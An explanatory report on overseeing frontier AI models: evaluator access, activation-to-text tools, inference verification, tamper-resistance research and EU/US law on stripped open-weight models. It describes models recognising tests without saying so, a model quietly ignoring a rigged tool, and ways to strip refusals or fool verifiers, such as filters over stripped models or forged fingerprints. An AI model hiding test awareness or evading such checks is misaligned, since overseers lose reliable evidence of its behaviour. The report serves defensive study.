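The developer of a closed model decides who can see more than text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models. The access included raw chains of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. Customers often don't see this working, but it is still text. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes, and was not designed to check customer safeguards.

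In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will assess risks and publish the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic gave them company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. The term "employee-like access" doesn't specify whether the team can see activations, though it could well include them, since some Anthropic employees work with activations every day. Access to internal tools also doesn't necessarily let a person inspect the probes on live traffic.

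These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

Redactions mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

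That assessment was about the pace of research and relied on different evidence from a probe test. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. A report on a probe could still run into the same difficulty. The details that would convince an outside expert, such as which attacks the probe misses, would also help an attacker, so readers might get METR's verdict with little of the evidence behind it.

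In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which both build tools for examining what happens inside models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Goodfire's usual methods need a model's activations, so it probably has access to some, though its agreed scope may be narrower than its expertise.

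Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. But METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

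The point about authority seems the most serious, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access. A test of a probe would be just as informative when METR ran it, but nobody could count on METR still having access to repeat it after the next update. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

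### Turning activations into text

An assessor with access to a model's activations gets thousands of numbers for every token. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates these numbers into ordinary language and can reveal things that nobody thought to train a probe to detect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the NLA's two copies of the model the verbaliser and the reconstructor. The verbaliser turns h, the activations for one token at one layer, into a description, z, and the reconstructor turns z back into numbers, R(z). Training reduces the average squared distance between the two lists:

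loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never had to read a list of activations in place of a word. The team therefore starts by training both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and describes what a model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

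In the main stage, the verbaliser describes new activations, and training rewards descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. To measure progress, the team compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives 0.3, the NLA explains 70% of the variation. The NLAs explained 30–40% after the head start alone and 60–80% once training finished.

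The two copies could in theory pass information in a private code that looks like English. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the tool found in Claude Opus 4.6

During the Claude Opus 4.6 audit, the team used an NLA to find out why an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. The team then suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt was in English but the answer was still in a foreign language.

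In another case, the team rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. A separate method for tracing a model's computations supported this explanation.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, its refusals may not predict what it will do for a real user. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this recognition in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned it in its output. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

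To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They could not confirm what the model had recognised, so they changed the conditions to see whether the figures moved as expected. More realistic prompts tended to lower the figures. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised them, and steering it away lowered them.

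That is decent evidence that the tool measures something real, but the percentages are rough. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens mostly fell outside the relevant passage.

### How far to trust the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false details. One included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that wasn't in the conversation. An auditor can catch an error like that by reading the conversation, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They advise confirming anything important by another method.

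They also ran a contest in which an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for other tools. NLAs trained on a later layer didn't reveal the motive at all.

An NLA takes too much compute to run on every token. It generates about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens would produce about 5 million tokens of description. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 data-centre chips.

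Anthropic has released the training code, finished NLAs for several open models, and a website where people can try them. Anyone can use these to examine those models, but Anthropic decides who can use an NLA on Claude. Anthropic also found that an NLA trained on one version of a model worked well on other fine-tuned versions, though it didn't study this carefully. If that holds for stripped models, a researcher could use a released NLA to see whether a stripped copy still recognises harmful requests. But an auditor can't use an NLA to check whether a host has a probe switched on, because an NLA examines only the model.

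### Which model answered?

An assessor may test one copy of a model while customers use another. Inference verification is meant to show that the answers people receive come from the tested model. There are four main methods, and most cover only the weights.

| Method | What the checker needs | Can it identify the weights? | Can it show that a probe ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Answers from the host and from a trusted copy | Only as a probability | No |
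| Activation fingerprint | The weights and a record from the host | Yes, within a tolerance | No |
| Hardware attestation | A signed report from the host's chip | Yes, if the report covers them | Yes, if the report covers the probe and its settings |
| Cryptographic proof | A commitment and a proof from the host | Yes | Not in the form Anthropic has built |

The statistical test is the only one that works without the host's cooperation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a host and from the original weights. They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate:

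difference = (average similarity within the original's answers) + (average similarity within the host's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

Suppose two answers from the original weights match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the host. If an original answer and a host answer also match at 12 positions on average, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To judge whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the checker can pool the answers, randomly split them into two sets many times, and recalculate the difference each time. The host fails if the real difference is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, so a host running the original weights has a 5% chance of failing.

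In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets about ten times each. The test typically caught an altered model 77.4% of the time. The alterations were compressing the weights, which saves money, and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. The test almost always detected a swap to an entirely different model, unless both models came from the Llama family.

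The team then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than $1, and 11 services failed. If all 31 had served the original models unchanged, only one or two would have failed by chance, so most of these failures probably reflected real differences. Some services differed more from the original than a different model would have. The likely causes include compression and mistakes in the host's settings, so a failure doesn't prove that the host was dishonest.

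### Would a statistical test catch a stripped model?

Gao and colleagues didn't try their test on stripped models. They did fine-tune a small Llama model on computer code, and the test could often detect the change from the model's Wikipedia answers, even after only 42 training steps. An edit to a model's refusals might also show up in ordinary text. Harmful prompts should work much better, because the gap Anthropic measured between GLM-5.3 and its stripped copy was so wide that a few dozen prompts would be enough to tell them apart.

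A host could hide the change by putting a text filter in front of the stripped model, since the customer would then see refusals again. Conversely, a host that serves the right weights and adds a good probe might fail the test on harmful prompts, because its blocked answers would differ from the original model's. If the test uses Wikipedia snippets and the probe never fires on them, the outputs won't show whether the probe is there.

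Closed models have no public weights to compare with, so a checker has to use the developer's own API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) does this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. Among the eight model configurations tested, one provider's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

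### Fingerprints and trusted chips

A cooperative host can provide stronger evidence. Sending all of a model's activations would take far too much data, so the host records a small selection, such as the largest few at regular intervals, and sends this fingerprint with the answer. The checker runs the same prompt and answer through its own copy of the weights and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process finished text all at once.

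Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to allow some tolerance. Too much lets a lightly compressed model pass, and too little makes honest hosts fail. A host could also cheat by writing the answer with a copy stripped of its safeguard, then running the original model over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint. To catch this, the checker also has to test whether the original model was likely to produce those words. For example, a model that normally refuses malware requests would be very unlikely to start a detailed answer to one.

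*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes a related method for services that already use cryptography to hide customers' data from the host. The method takes fingerprints of the model's scores for possible next tokens. For one pass through a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model, it was about 15 times faster than the best cryptographic proof available at the time, but its guarantees are weaker.

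Hardware attestation relies on a feature of some data-centre processors, which can run software in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the software loads, the processor computes a short number from it, called a measurement, and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. If even one byte of the loaded software has changed, the two don't match. The model runs more or less as usual, so this takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof.

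Attestation is the most practical way to check for a probe, because the measurement can cover the whole serving stack. It needs to include the probe's learned numbers, its threshold, and the code that acts on its score, or a host could load the right probe with a useless threshold. Someone also has to work out the correct measurement. Anyone can do this for an open-source stack, but a provider that keeps its probe secret would need a trusted assessor to examine the software and vouch for the measurement. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way to extract the key.

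### Cryptographic proof

A customer can check a cryptographic proof without trusting the host's hardware or having a copy of the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The host first publishes a commitment, a file computed from the weights that ties the host to them without revealing them. For each request, the host runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produced that reply. The customer's software then checks the proof against the commitment.

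The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Making the commitment took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof was 18.78 MB and took about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Most of the extra computation falls on the host, where each chip did about 1/72 as much work as when running the model normally, and about 1/94 as much at the heaviest load.

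Few services could afford to prove every reply at that price. Proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to the computing bill, but the host would have to commit to its replies before learning which ones it must prove.

If the software is correct, forging a proof should be practically impossible, whereas a statistical test has a known error rate. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. The team also wrote a second, slower checker in Lean, and the two checkers agreed on every test proof.

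A proof identifies the weights but doesn't show that they are safe. A host that commits to a model whose safeguards have been removed can still produce valid proofs, so the customer also needs to know which model the commitment belongs to. For an open model, the host can let others compare the commitment with the public weight file. For a closed model, an assessor could test the model and confirm that the commitment matches it.

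FlashProve's proofs cover only the model and its reply, so they don't show that a probe ran. A linear probe needs far less computation than the model, so a future version could in principle also prove that the probe's score stayed below a fixed threshold, without revealing the probe. Customers would still need someone with access to test whether the probe catches anything.

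## Can a safeguard survive changes to the weights?

Only safeguards stored in the weights stay with a downloaded model, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Researchers have tried for several years to make such changes harder or less useful. They have had little success protecting a model's refusals, but more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start.

### Resistance as a cost

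Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A defence can only increase the effort required.

Researchers usually count the effort in fine-tuning steps. In each step, training software runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired answers more likely. Effort can also mean money, skill, or the work of collecting examples.

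A safeguard that withstands a weak attack may fail under a stronger one. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scores attacked models for harmfulness from 0 to 1. Against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and few harmful examples, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, every model tested with Booster scored at least 0.82.

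Testers also have to report what the model can still do after the attack. When Hossain and colleagues made Qwen3-8B as harmful as possible without regard for the damage to its abilities, its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge exam, fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to any request but can't help much with it. Testers need to measure the model's abilities before the attack too, because a defence can look strong simply by making the model worse at everything.

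### Willingness and knowledge

A model can help someone make a weapon only if it complies with the request and has learned the relevant facts. Refusal training affects only compliance. Removing the refusal direction makes a model comply but doesn't teach it any facts, so a model that never learned how to make a virus more infectious still couldn't explain how. It would probably give a confident wrong answer.

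Someone could still fine-tune the model on the relevant science or paste the science into a prompt, but they would have to find the dangerous material first. Getting a model to comply with harmful requests again is much easier, since a few examples of a model complying with such requests can be enough.

Most published defences try to make refusals survive changes to the weights. A smaller group tries to keep knowledge of a subject out of the model, and the test for these is whether the model can learn or relearn it.

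### Training against simulated tampering

The best-known attempt to protect safeguards by anticipating the attack is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The developer makes a copy of the model, tampers with the copy, and checks how harmful it has become. Training then adjusts the original so that the next tampered copy will come out safer. This repeats many times. Methods of this kind minimise a sum of the following form:

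loss = ordinary loss of the model + λ × penalty on the tampered copy

The ordinary loss is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. The penalty is high when the simulated attack succeeds, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Tamirisa and colleagues used the approach both to restrict knowledge useful for weapons and to preserve refusals. They concluded that their method, TAR, was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered. Qi and colleagues later found that changing the random seed, the training software or the fine-tuning data, all of which a real attacker can vary, was enough to overturn the original conclusions about TAR and another defence, RepNoise.

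In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker simply continues the same attack for longer. They first reviewed fifteen defences and grouped them into two broad strategies. "Anchoring" defences try to stop the model learning harmful behaviour. Some train it to keep refusing while its weights or activations are slightly disturbed, and others scramble the activations that harmful answers depend on. "Self-destruction" defences let the attack proceed but try to ruin the model in the process. One of these, CTRAP, simulates a harmful training step and teaches the resulting copy to answer ordinary questions with a fixed error token.

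Each of these methods relies on a guess about the attacker, such as how far the weights will move or how long the attack will last. The developer has to commit to that guess before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how large an attack to run.

Zloczower and colleagues attacked six defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes and repeated each attack at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. In all 72, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The average increase was 0.372 on a 0-to-1 scale, though the smallest was only 0.022. At the fastest speed, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528. In most runs the defences also did little to delay the increase, because harmfulness rose during the first pass,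 over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

Some of the attacks did reduce the model's general ability. When Zephyr protected by CTRAP was attacked, its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and its average score on four general tests fell from 57% to 50%, which is a real loss but far short of self-destruction.

The one combination that held was Zephyr with a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. However, the protected Zephyr scored only 43% on the general tests before any attack, compared with 66% for the unprotected model. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, and the model's general score dropped from 46% to 26%. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once and can't rule out that VAA on Zephyr would also fail under a longer attack.

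### TamperBench and the 21-model test

Developers of defences have mostly tested their own work, using different attacks and different measures of harm, so the results are hard to compare. TamperBench runs the same tests on every model. Its main results cover 21 models and nine attacks, with 40 configurations of each attack per model.

Five of the nine attacks are variants of fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, including examples in other languages. A sixth uses harmful fine-tuning to make the model give way to a particular kind of jailbreak. Two fine-tune it on harmless data to test what a user might break by accident. The last disturbs the model's activations while it runs. None of the nine removes the refusal direction.

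For the safety score, a language model judges whether each answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The benchmark combines these judgments into the score from 0 to 1. Hossain and colleagues measured usefulness by giving each model 560 MMLU-Pro questions before and after the attack. They kept the most harmful configuration that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value. Without this limit, the benchmark would reward attacks that destroy the model's usefulness.

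All 21 models failed, with the most damaging attack on each producing a score above 0.74. Jailbreak-based fine-tuning was usually the most effective attack, with an average score of 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective. Even fine-tuning on harmless data left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average score of 0.35, so a company could weaken a model's refusals unintentionally.

The 21 included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened and published. Two of these, CRL and TAR, showed some benefit. CRL trains a model to keep its activations for harmful and harmless requests further apart, and the TAR version was the original team's own release.

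| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst harmfulness after tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | About 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 18% |

CRL helped mainly against accidental damage, where it lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR ranks first for resistance, but it cut the model's exam score by more than half before any attack. Part of that loss came from the model ignoring the instruction to answer with a letter. Even with a more forgiving grader, the model scored only 24%, so an attacker who wanted a capable model would start from a different one.

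How well TAR appears to work also depends on the judge. With a second, smaller judge, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model, a much larger gap than the main judge's scores showed in the worst case.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights. TAR again did best, but only narrowly. It lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two. Booster, CRL and two more stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. The other two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The defences used the default settings from their original papers, so better tuning might help. Tuning did help against the weak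 attack, but not the strong one.

Being larger doesn't seem to protect a model. Most of the models tested had no more than 8 billion weights, but in a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after the same kind of harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

In 2026 the University of Waterloo in Canada announced that a team it led with FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group, had successfully tampered with all 21 open-weight models it tested. The announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, names TamperBench as the tool and the paper, so the announcement and the paper report the same study and shouldn't count as independent evidence. It describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models, which slightly overstates their popularity because they include raw versions that developers hadn't yet trained as assistants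 and five hardened copies of one Llama model. The study is better evidence about small models and published defences than about the strongest open-weight models people use today.

### Unlearning

If refusals are so hard to protect, a developer could try to remove the dangerous knowledge instead. Unlearning does this after the model has been trained. The developer assembles a "forget" set of material on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of everything worth keeping, and trains the model to minimise:

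loss = suppression loss on the forget set + λ × retention loss on the retain set

The first part lowers the probability of correct answers on the unwanted subject, and the second keeps other answers as they were. Another technique, circuit breaking, trains the model to produce scrambled activations instead of useful ones when prompted on the unwanted subject.

A model trained to unlearn a subject can do badly on tests of it and still relearn it quickly. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at best, while developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

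The likely explanation is that unlearning hides knowledge more than it erases it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) took a model protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned it on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to the biology the safeguard was meant to block. The model rapidly regained its knowledge of that biology. It can't have learned the biology from those articles, so it must have had the knowledge all along.

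Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, so that a model that complies will mislead the user. Casper and colleagues say it is still difficult to scale this up, make the false beliefs hold across different questions, and avoid disturbing related true ones.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop the model learning the material in the first place. They removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons from the text used in pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns most of what it knows. They then trained models from scratch on the remaining text.

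The filter has two stages. The first looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data, and about 92% of documents pass this way. In the second stage, a small text classifier reads the rest and decides whether each is really about the unwanted subject. For example, it would keep a page that tells people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

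The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same at first, but in a final phase of training on higher-quality text it used the classifier and removed about half as much as the strong filter.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests outside biology. They did no better than chance on questions about the forbidden subject when they had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options. They did somewhat better when they could see the options, possibly because a model can learn tricks for multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject.

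O'Brien and colleagues tested tampering by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out of their training data. The models learned some of it but remained well below the unfiltered model. By their estimate, this was more than ten times the resistance of the best defences applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on the encyclopaedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, made no difference to the filtered models because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

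This is the most encouraging result on tamper resistance so far, but it has clear gaps. The most important is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this at first, but fine-tuning the model and then giving it the abstract defeated every defence and combination of defences they tried.

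Search tools widen that gap, because an agent can look up the missing science. It might still use what it finds less well than a model trained on the field would, just as a beginner gets less out of a literature search than a biologist does. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models, and the usefulness of filtering could depend on the answer.

Filtering also works for only some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project that had removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from its training data, and these didn't consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because being rude or agreeing to a harmful request doesn't take precise knowledge. Expertise in virology does, and it comes from a small share of documents that a filter can find. Removing all knowledge of software flaws to prevent hacking would also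 make a model useless to defenders.

It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to bigger models. The study's models were small, had not been trained as chat assistants, and were far from the best of their size. Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found a version of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Companies rarely publish how much they filter or how, so it is hard to tell whether filtering itself doesn't work or was done poorly.

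A developer has to decide on data filtering before pretraining, and correcting a mistake may mean training the model again. Filtering also can't help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Blocking later learning

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a method intended to make a finished model bad at learning one chosen subject while leaving it able to learn others.

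Their method uses the gates inside each layer, which control how much different parts of the layer contribute. In the Llama and Qwen models they tested, a gate turns its input u into an output using this curve:

gate(u) = u × σ(u)

Here σ is the same logistic function that probes use. Fine-tuning changes the weights behind a gate in proportion to the slope of the curve at u. When u is 0, the slope is 0.5. When u is −10, its magnitude is about 0.0004, more than a thousand times smaller, so fine-tuning can barely change those weights through that gate.

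The developer first fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and records which gates' inputs rise. These are probably the gates that an attacker's training would use. The developer then trains the original model to push the inputs of those gates far below zero whenever the forbidden subject comes up. The same training suppresses answers on the subject and preserves ordinary ones.

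Li and colleagues tested this on models with 1 to 9 billion weights, using facts about invented authors so that the models couldn't already know them. The developer used one set of facts for the defence, and the attacker then fine-tuned the model on the same set or a different one about the same authors. The table shows the percentage of the attacker's material that each model could reproduce after five passes through that material, so lower is better for the defence.

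| Model | No defence | Defended, attacker uses different facts | Defended, attacker uses the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen, 2 billion | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

The good results in the last column depend on the developer guessing exactly which facts the attacker will use. With different facts, the defence helped modestly on most models and not at all on the largest, where the attacked model learned nearly everything with or without it. Even when the facts were the same, an older unlearning method called NPO did almost as well on four of the six models.

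The method is also weaker than the arithmetic suggests. It depends on bringing the average slope of the chosen gates close to zero on the attacker's material, but in the 2-billion-weight Qwen model that slope fell by only about 23%. It also fell by 11% on ordinary text, although the defended models could still learn harmless subjects.

In a second test, Li and colleagues tried to remove real knowledge from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, and stop the model relearning it. After an attack, the model scored 34.1% on the biology questions with the defence and 65.4% without it. The best existing method scored 34.8%, and guessing would give 25%. The attack lasted only 150 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used up to 10,000. Controlling what a model can learn later seems worth pursuing, but this version hasn't yet been tested against a determined attacker.

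### How much resistance would be enough?

Even 10,000 steps is not much training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who can run 100 steps already has the machines and the skill to run thousands more. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack lasting thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The examples may cost far more than the computing. Other researchers spent over $200,000 making the benchmark and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack, and that material is a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker could need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble a good set. This is a rough guess because, as they note, researchers don't yet understand well how the effort put into such a set affects the attack's success. The estimate also applies only to examples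 that teach knowledge, since examples of a model complying with harmful requests are cheap and public.

The work of removing a safeguard falls mainly on the first person to succeed, because everyone else can download the modified weights if that person shares them. Tamper resistance therefore works best against people who would have to do the work themselves, and against groups that would rather not share what they have made.

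Casper and colleagues list tamper-resistant training as one of 16 open technical problems for open-weight models. They suggest training against a wider range of attacks, running the defences for longer, and building them in during pretraining, but say that methods applied after pretraining may have a fundamental limit. Defences are also hard to compare because TamperBench, the broadest common test, has so far covered only those that rely on refusal. It hasn't covered pretraining filtering, which has the best results.

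## Who is legally responsible when a safeguard is removed?

Suppose an American company trains a large language model and publishes the weights. A programmer in France removes the model's refusals and uploads the altered copy to a model repository. A hosting firm in Ireland sells access to that copy, and one of its customers uses it to write malware that shuts down a clinic.

The customer has committed a crime almost everywhere. The other four parties' legal duties depend on binding law, which courts and regulators can enforce, and on contract, mainly the licence that comes with the weights. Official guidance also matters because it explains how a regulator interprets the law, though it doesn't bind a court.

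The main AI rules in the EU and the US regulate whoever trained the model and place few obligations on the programmer, the repository or the host. The exception is sexual imagery, where the EU and the UK passed laws in 2026 that can apply to people who alter or supply a tool for making it.

| Rule | Force | Whom it reaches in a case like this |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Binding law | The developer, with safety duties only for the most advanced models |
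| European Commission guidelines of July 2025 | Guidance | The programmer, but only after a very large modification |
| EU ban on AI-made sexual abuse imagery, from 2 December 2026 | Binding law | Developers, modifiers, hosts and users, if the system makes such imagery |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Instructions to federal agencies | The developer, if it volunteers; the customer, through existing criminal law |
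| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Binding state law | Developers of frontier models |
| UK offences on image generators | Criminal law | Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies one |
| Model licence | Contract and copyright | People who use or copy the model, depending on its terms |

### What the developer owes in Europe

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even from outside the EU (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act calls this party the provider.

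The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the official text as of July 2026, lists four basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two. None of the four concerns refusals, so a company could release a modest open-weight model that refuses nothing without breaking this part of the Act.

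Safety duties apply only to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk, and the Commission can designate others. The open-source exemption doesn't cover these models. According to SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, their providers must conduct adversarial testing and assess and mitigate risks from the models' development, release or use.

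Article 55 doesn't mention people who remove safeguards. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a hint. They explain that someone who modifies a model very heavily should take over responsibility for it, partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification changes the risk.

But a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the refusals. The creator of a removal tool said he had stripped them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to the law firm Akerman's summary of a May 2026 *Financial Times* investigation. A developer that tested a systemic-risk model only with its refusals intact would therefore struggle to argue that it had assessed the risks of releasing the weights. This inference rests on non-binding guidance, so a court could reject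 it.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice approved by the EU's AI Office and a board of member states. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and may count that in their favour when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign have to explain their own measures and may face more requests for information.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require further safeguards, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work well for a model behind an API, but it couldn't retrieve the French programmer's copy.

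Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the two models at the centre of the *Financial Times* investigation. For now, the Commission has more power over new models than over many of the older ones whose safeguards people have been removing for years.

### Why the programmer falls below the threshold

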